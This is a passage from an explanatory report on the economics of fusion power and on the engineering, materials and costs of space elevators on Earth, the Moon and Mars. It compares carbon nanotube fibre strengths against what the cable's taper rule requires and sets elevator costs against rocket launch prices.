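Fusion has a better chance in places with little room for wind and solar power. Fusion plants need customers who want power almost constantly, so they are poorly suited to supplying the last 5% of demand, which the wind and batteries in the comparison don't cover. A fusion plant costs almost as much when it is idle, so running it 5% of the time would push the cost above $3,500 per megawatt-hour.

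Data centres are such customers. Technology companies have already agreed to buy power from fusion plants that have not been built, and they may pay extra for a reliable supply, especially where a grid connection would take years. Their orders could support the first few plants, but not the tens of thousands that a low experience rate requires.

In a model described by the MIT Climate Portal, fusion has a larger role in Europe. It grows with electricity demand from 2035 to 2050, then replaces ageing wind farms from 2050 to 2070, because wind power gets cheaper more slowly than solar. Fusion can be a useful part of the mixed system there without being cheaper than the cheapest solar power at noon. Its success still depends on construction costs and on how early the first plants open.

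Some fusion technology may earn money even without power plants. Dering and colleagues find that fusion companies are moving into products they can sell now, such as magnets and lasers.

Very fast economic growth would at first favour solar power. A solar farm with batteries takes one to two years to build once it has permits and a grid connection, while even the tenth fusion plant would take about six. An economy that doubled every two years would grow eightfold in those six years. Eventually, though, land would run short. If solar farms produce an average of 10 watts per square metre, meeting the world's current electricity use would take an area about the size of Germany, and meeting a hundred times that would take nearly a quarter of the Earth's land. Fusion's small footprint could then be worth its higher cost.

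## Space elevators

A space elevator would be a cable rising from the equator into space, with vehicles that climb it instead of riding on rockets. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky suggested a "sky ladder" in 1895 (Bentley, 2026, *Just one cable now stands between us and space elevators, say scientists*). Nobody can yet make the cable, whereas fusion's main difficulty is likely to be cost.

A space elevator's cable would hang down from space. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, circles the Earth once a day and so stays above the same spot. Below that height, gravity pulls the cable down more strongly than the Earth's rotation flings it outwards, while above it the outward effect is stronger. A cable that extends far enough in both directions therefore stays taut. Pugno puts the necessary length at about 150,000 km, or less with a counterweight at the far end, in *On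 the Strength of the Carbon Nanotube-Based Space Elevator Cable*.

The engineer Bradley Edwards produced the best-known design in the early 2000s. Discover describes it as a ribbon three feet wide and thinner than paper, stretching 62,000 miles (100,000 km) from a platform off Ecuador.

### The taper rule

Each point on the lower cable has to hold up everything beneath it, so tension rises all the way to geostationary orbit. To keep the stress (force per unit of area) constant, the cable must get thicker as the tension rises. But the extra material has weight too, so the cable above it must be thicker still. For a small step upwards,

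fractional increase in area = (density ÷ strength) × net downward pull per kilogram × height of the step

Adding up the steps from the ground to geostationary orbit gives

thickest area ÷ thinnest area = exp(4.85 × 10^7 × density ÷ strength)

Density is in kilograms per cubic metre and strength is in pascals. The constant is the energy in joules needed to raise one kilogram to geostationary orbit along the cable.

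Pugno applies the rule to three materials. One gigapascal (GPa) is about the stress in a wire one square millimetre in cross-section with 100 kg hanging from it. Carbon nanotubes are one-atom-thick sheets of carbon rolled into tubes a few billionths of a metre wide.

| Material | Density | Strength | Exponent | Thickest area ÷ thinnest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 7,900 | 5 GPa | 77 | about 10^33 |
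| Kevlar | 1,440 | 3.6 GPa | 19 | about 270 million |
| Ideal carbon nanotubes | 1,300 | 100 GPa | 0.63 | 1.9 |

If a steel cable had a cross-section of one square millimetre at the ground, its width at the top would be more than 200 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A Kevlar cable would be about 16 metres wide at the top, and a cable of ideal nanotubes would hardly widen at all.

Because strength is in the exponent, doubling it reduces the ratio to its square root. If engineers leave a safety margin by loading the cable to only half its breaking strength, the ratio is squared.

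The ratio of 1.9 for nanotubes is slightly too favourable because it combines the strength of the tube's wall with a density that includes the hollow core. Using the density of a flat carbon sheet, 2,300 kg per cubic metre, gives a ratio of about 3. The nanotube calculations below use that density.

The rule also explains why a cable has no single required strength. Bentley says it must be 50 times as strong as steel, while Moore (2026), in *First 'space elevator'*, says 100 times. Scientific papers often give 63 GPa, but that is for a cable of constant thickness. A tapered cable can be made of weaker material if the cable is heavy enough.

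### How strong real fibres are

The strongest samples are very short.

| Sample | Length tested | Strength | Area ratio for an Earth elevator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 single nanotubes | a few thousandths of a millimetre | 25–66 GPa | 87 to 5 |
| Best single nanotube | 1.5 mm | 122 GPa | 2.5 |
| Bundle of seven nanotubes | 1.5 mm | 88 GPa | 3.6 |
| Single-crystal graphene | microscopic | 130 GPa | 2.4 |
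| Continuous nanotube fibre | kilometre-scale fibre, tested at many points | 4.1 GPa per g/cm³ | about 140,000 |

The first row comes from *Strength of carbon nanotubes depends on their chemical structures* (Takakura, Beppu and colleagues, 2019), and the next two come from *Carbon nanotube bundles with tensile strength over 80 GPa* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). The graphene figure comes from the *June-July 2026 Newsletter* of the International Space Elevator Consortium, an advocacy group.

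Niu, He and colleagues (2025) made the long fibre in *Continuous carbon nanotube fiber with an extremely high average specific strength*. Per unit of density, the measure the taper rule requires, it is about 1.6 times as strong as Kevlar. But a cable made from it would have to weigh about 260 million tonnes to hold one 20-tonne climber, even without a safety margin or counterweight. The cable would weigh about 1,900 tonnes if it had the 80 GPa strength that Bai and colleagues reported for their bundles.

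A 2024 paper, *New strategy to obtain carbon nanotube fibers with higher dynamic strength*, reports a strength of 14 GPa under sudden impact for another nanotube fibre. An elevator cable, however, has to carry a steady load for years.

### Why longer pieces are weaker

A nanotube breaks at its worst defect, and a longer tube is more likely to contain a severe one. Takakura and colleagues' test pieces contained only about a million atoms each, yet they were several times weaker than theory predicts for perfect tubes. Pugno estimates that defects would reduce a full-length cable's strength by at least 70% from its theoretical value, and concludes that the elevator would break if built to the designs of the time.

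Bundles also lose strength when some tubes are tighter than others, because the tighter tubes take most of the load and snap first. Bai and colleagues found that untreated bundles withstood 92 GPa with two tubes, 82 with three and 70 with seven. When they stretched and relaxed the tubes to even out the tension, the seven-tube figure rose to 88. Physics Today's *Carbon nanotubes share the load* (2018) reports that their bundles contained at most 15 tubes.

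Most long fibres consist of short, overlapping tubes, which can slide apart before they break. *Mechanical Properties of Twisted Carbon Nanotube Bundles with Carbon Linkers* argues that this weak grip between tubes limits such fibres more than defects do. If so, manufacturers could make much better fibres from imperfect tubes by growing the tubes longer or linking them together. But links can also cause damage. Bai and colleagues note that earlier researchers joined tubes with electron beams, which made the bundles stiffer but seriously weakened them.

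Graphene, the same carbon sheet laid flat, has similar problems. ISEC's *Space Elevator Tether Materials* reports single crystals half a metre long, and kilometre lengths of graphene made of many small crystals. Neither is good enough for a cable yet. The bond between stacked layers is also about 35 times too weak to support a 20-tonne climber without slipping. ISEC proposes pressing the layers together hard enough to form diamond-like "spot welds".

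Factories would also have to work much faster. At the current two metres a minute, one production line would take 95 years to make a single layer 100,000 km long, and ISEC expects the thickest part of the cable to have about 12,000 layers.

### What faster research could change

Chemical bonds set the upper limit on strength. Takakura and colleagues put the theoretical strength of nanotubes at 100–200 GPa, and research cannot make carbon bonds stronger. The lower figure equals about 43 GPa per g/cm³, roughly ten times the strength of Niu and colleagues' fibre. The limit therefore allows an Earth elevator, and most of the gap between the fibre and the limit exists because we don't know how to make long, nearly perfect material.

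A cable with an area ratio of 100, loaded to half its breaking strength, needs a specific strength of about 21 GPa per g/cm³, which is five times that of today's long fibre and half the theoretical limit. But if Pugno's 70% loss is unavoidable, the best possible cable reaches only 13 GPa per g/cm³, and keeping the same safety margin raises the area ratio to about 1,700. The elevator's feasibility therefore depends heavily on how many defects manufacturers can eliminate, which nobody knows.

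Kevlar went on sale in the early 1970s, and the gain from Kevlar to Niu and colleagues' fibre works out at roughly 0.9% a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain would take almost 180 years, or 18 if research went ten times as fast. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, though, and one new way of growing nanotubes could bring most of the gain at once.

Researchers already know which materials are strong enough for a space elevator but need a way to manufacture them, so AI programs that search for new materials are less useful here than they might seem. For example, Takakura and colleagues' formula predicts which nanotube structures are strongest, but factories would have to grow only those structures. AI could suggest growing conditions or find defects in images, but laboratories would still have to make the fibre and pull it until it broke. In ISEC's *Newsletter 2026 Nov-Dec* (2026),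 the group's president calls a large role for AI in designing elevators "a foregone conclusion", but this is an expectation and doesn't show that AI has produced a stronger fibre.

### Debris, lightning, oscillation and power

**Debris.** Pugno estimates that any object wider than about 10 cm could cut the cable. The US military was tracking about 8,000 such objects at the time, enough for one to hit a stationary cable every 250 days on average. With five times as many, one would hit it every 50 days. Edwards proposed moving the cable to avoid them. Smaller particles would make holes, and single oxygen atoms in the upper atmosphere would erode the surface, so the cable would also need a metal coating and regular repairs.

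Lightning could burn through a thin carbon ribbon, because carbon conducts electricity. *The Feasibility of Space Elevators*, from the student website Not Exactly Writing Rocket Science, lists this among the main structural risks. Operators could reduce the risk by floating the base in a part of the ocean with few storms.

**Oscillation.** The cable would vibrate like a very long string, and the pull of the Moon and Sun could build up the motion if it matched the cable's natural rhythm. Pugno's approximate formula is

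period = 2 × length × √(density ÷ stress)

A cable 91,000 km long under 63 GPa would have a period of about 7 hours, safely away from the Sun's 12-hour cycle. A weaker fibre has to work at lower stress, which lengthens the period, and at about 18 GPa per g/cm³ the period would reach 12 hours. Designers could avoid that match by changing the cable's length and counterweight.

**Power.** Lifting a 20-tonne climber to geostationary orbit takes about a terajoule, or 270 megawatt-hours. At $44 per megawatt-hour, the price of power from new solar farms, that energy costs about $12,000, or 60 cents per kilogram. Delivering the power is harder. At 200 km/h the trip takes seven and a half days, and the climber needs about 11 megawatts at the start, when gravity is strongest. ISEC's main options are solar panels, lasers and microwave beams, and its president calls the choice "an open question". Climbers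 on the way down have to get rid of more than a terajoule.

Edwards's team found no hazard that looked like a "showstopper", according to The Space Review, and Edwards considered the fibre the main obstacle. That is reasonable for each hazard separately, but together they make the fibre harder to produce, because a cable that must move around debris, carry a coating and support repair vehicles needs extra strength.

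### The cost compared with rockets

Edwards estimated that one elevator would cost $10 billion, according to Centauri Dreams. The Japan Space Elevator Association estimated ¥1 trillion, or $12.5 billion, SciTechDaily reported. The construction company Obayashi, which wants to finish an elevator by 2050, expects it to cost at least $100 billion, according to Supercar Blondie's *The plan to build a tower to space*. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Space Elevator Construction Concept* describes Obayashi's plan, which has a 96,000 km cable and 100-ton climbers. All these estimates are closer to targets than to prices because they assume a fibre that nobody can make.

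Lower cost estimates usually leave out construction. Scientific American reported a workshop estimate of $1.50 per kilogram to geostationary orbit, compared with $22,000 on the space shuttle, but the $1.50 would cover little besides electricity.

The next table includes construction costs. It assumes that investors need a 7% return over 20 years, that one climber leaves each day, that 70% of a climber's weight is cargo, and that climbers on Edwards's elevator weigh 20 tonnes. Launching to low orbit on the cheapest rockets now costs roughly $2,500 per kilogram. NASA's study of space-based solar power assumed $1,000, and SpaceX hopes for $200. The table triples these prices as a rough allowance for the extra trip to geostationary orbit.

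| Way of reaching geostationary orbit | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Space shuttle | $22,000 |
| Cheapest rockets today | $7,500 |
| Rockets at $1,000 to low orbit | $3,000 |
| Rockets at $200 to low orbit | $600 |
| Obayashi's elevator, full | $370 |
| Obayashi's elevator, a quarter full | $1,500 |
| Edwards's elevator, full | $185 |
| Edwards's elevator, a quarter full | $740 |

Compared with launching on the shuttle, Edwards's elevator would have paid for itself with less than 1% of its capacity in use. If the price of rocket launches falls to $600, Edwards's elevator would have to be at least 31% full and Obayashi's at least 62% full. At that price, Obayashi's elevator couldn't compete even when full if construction cost twice as much as planned. Cheap reusable rockets could therefore remove most of the elevator's advantage before anyone makes the cable.

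Rockets also have an advantage for reaching low orbit, where most satellites operate. A climber 400 km up moves far too slowly to orbit, so anything it released would fall. Cargo has to be released at least about 23,000 km up to enter an orbit that misses the atmosphere.

As with fusion, AI could also improve the competing technology, which here is rockets. Rocket companies learn from every flight and sell launches while they improve. An elevator earns nothing until the whole cable is in place, so its builders cannot start with a small version and bring the cost down through experience. Cheap rockets would, however, make the first cable less expensive to launch.

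A much larger economy would strengthen the case for an elevator if it sent enough cargo into high orbits. ISEC promises 170,000 tonnes a year. Carrying that much would take more than thirty cables if each sent up one 20-tonne climber a day, so the plan needs much larger climbers. It also needs customers for all that capacity.

### The Moon and Mars

The cable problem is much easier where gravity is weaker. The constant in the taper rule is 4.85 × 10^7 for the Earth, but about 0.95 × 10^7 for Mars and 0.27 × 10^7 for the Moon.

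| Material | Earth | Mars | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel at 5 GPa | 10^33 | 3 million | 71 |
| Kevlar | 270 million | 45 | 3 |
| Niu and colleagues' fibre | 140,000 | 10 | 2 |

With a safety margin of two, Kevlar's ratio is about 9 on the Moon and 2,000 on Mars, so existing fibres are strong enough for the Moon. Mars would probably need the newer nanotube fibre, whose ratio with the same margin is about 100. A Martian cable would also have to avoid Phobos, a moon that orbits below stationary height.

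The Moon turns too slowly for the Earth design to work there. A lunar cable would instead hang towards the Earth, through the point where the two bodies' pulls balance. *The Spaceline* (2019) describes a version that engineers could build with current technology. NASA funded an earlier study by Pearson, Levin and colleagues, *Lunar Space Elevators for Cislunar Space Development* (2005).

Faster improvement in fibres would therefore do little for a lunar elevator. The elevator needs enough traffic to pay for a cable tens of thousands of kilometres long, and rockets can serve a small lunar base without it. Mining or manufacturing on the Moon could provide that traffic, and a richer economy might pay for both the industry and the elevator.
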